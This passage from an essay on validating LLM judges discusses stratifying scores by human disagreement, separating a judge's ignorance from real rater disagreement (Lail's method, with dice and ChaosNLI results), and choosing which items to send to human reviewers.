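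Reporting separate figures keeps all the data and lets readers decide how much the contested items matter to them. For example, a developer of a cautious assistant could see that a model lost mainly on prompts where people disagreed about whether it should refuse. He et al. recommend reporting the number of items and the level of human agreement for each stratum, along with a score for a held-out rater. They also ask benchmark makers to publish every individual rating so that others can repeat the analysis with different cut-offs.

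The main difficulty is cost. Each item needs several human ratings, and a random sample may contain very few items in one of the strata. For his study of nine judges, Kohli drew equal numbers of items from the thirds of ChaosNLI with low, medium and high human disagreement. This gives enough items at each level, but researchers then have to reweight the overall average to reflect the original mix.

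I think this should be the default for validating a judge, because researchers can always remove items afterwards, but readers can't reconstruct the strata from the average alone. It doesn't help with new items, because nobody has rated them yet.

### Sending items to people

He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for contested items. They argue that a judge's verdict on these items depends on whose preferences it happens to match, while a person can at least be asked to explain the choice. But in daily use, contested items have to be identified before any person has seen them, usually from the judge's own uncertainty.

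Lail (2026) points out in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* that this signal can mean two different things. Suppose a judge estimates for each of two items that half of people would say "yes". For the first item, 100 people have already split evenly. The estimate for the second is a guess made without any labels. Both estimates look equally uncertain, but asking more people would teach us something only about the second item.

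Lail's method separates uncertainty due to ignorance from disagreement among people by treating the judge's prediction as equivalent to a number of human labels. Suppose a prediction that 80% of people will say "yes" counts as five labels, four "yes" and one "no". If five real people then give one "yes" and four "no", the combined estimate is five "yes" out of ten, or 50%. The more labels and trusted predictions an estimate is based on, the less of its uncertainty comes from ignorance, and the rest comes from expected disagreement among people.

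Lail first tested this on 500 three-sided dice with known biases. GPT-5.6 Terra read a description of each die, predicted how 100 rolls would turn out, and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. In this table, an error of 0 is a perfect prediction and 2 is the worst possible.

| What the description revealed | Average error | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| A weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
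| The direction of the bias | 0.34 | 59.1 |
| Nearly everything | 0.007 | 14.8 |

The judge's confidence was highest when it had no information to go on, and quite low when its predictions were almost perfect. Sending the cases with the lowest confidence to people would have worked no better than choosing cases at random. Lail's estimate of how much information the judge lacked tracked the actual error much better, with a rank correlation of 0.66.

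The second test used 3,113 ChaosNLI sentence pairs, each with 0 to 10 of its human labels revealed. Lail compared rules for choosing the 10% of items that should get more labels. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 15.0 units of error, choosing the items with the fewest labels removed 14.3, and choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. The first two results were close because, by the method's estimate, the judge's predictions were worth about five labels on nearly every item, so only the label counts distinguished one item from another. On this evidence, a developer with uneven label counts could choose the items with the fewest labels.

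Lail concludes that experts should label items that a judge lacks the information to label, rather than items on which experts really disagree. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* seems to recommend the opposite, since it proposes assigning more raters to items that are likely to divide people. With five raters, the typical error in an estimated share is 22 percentage points if people are evenly split and 13 if they are split nine to one. Extra raters therefore help to measure a split whose size is unknown but add little once it is known, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to.

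Finding contested items, rather than the judge's mistakes, requires a signal of human disagreement. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) had a model answer several narrow questions about each comment and measured how much the answers varied. With six questions about different kinds of toxicity, this variation ranked a contested comment above an uncontested one about 75% of the time. With three questions about sarcasm, coded language and the comment's target, the figure was 52%, barely better than chance. The method works only if the questions cover what people disagree about, which a developer would first have to learn from human ratings.

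How a contested item should be reviewed depends on why raters disagree about it. If some overlooked a fact, one careful expert may settle it. If they disagree about whether a model should help with a request, a single reviewer only replaces the judge's verdict with one person's preference. Those items should go to several people, or to whoever is responsible for the model's refusal policy.
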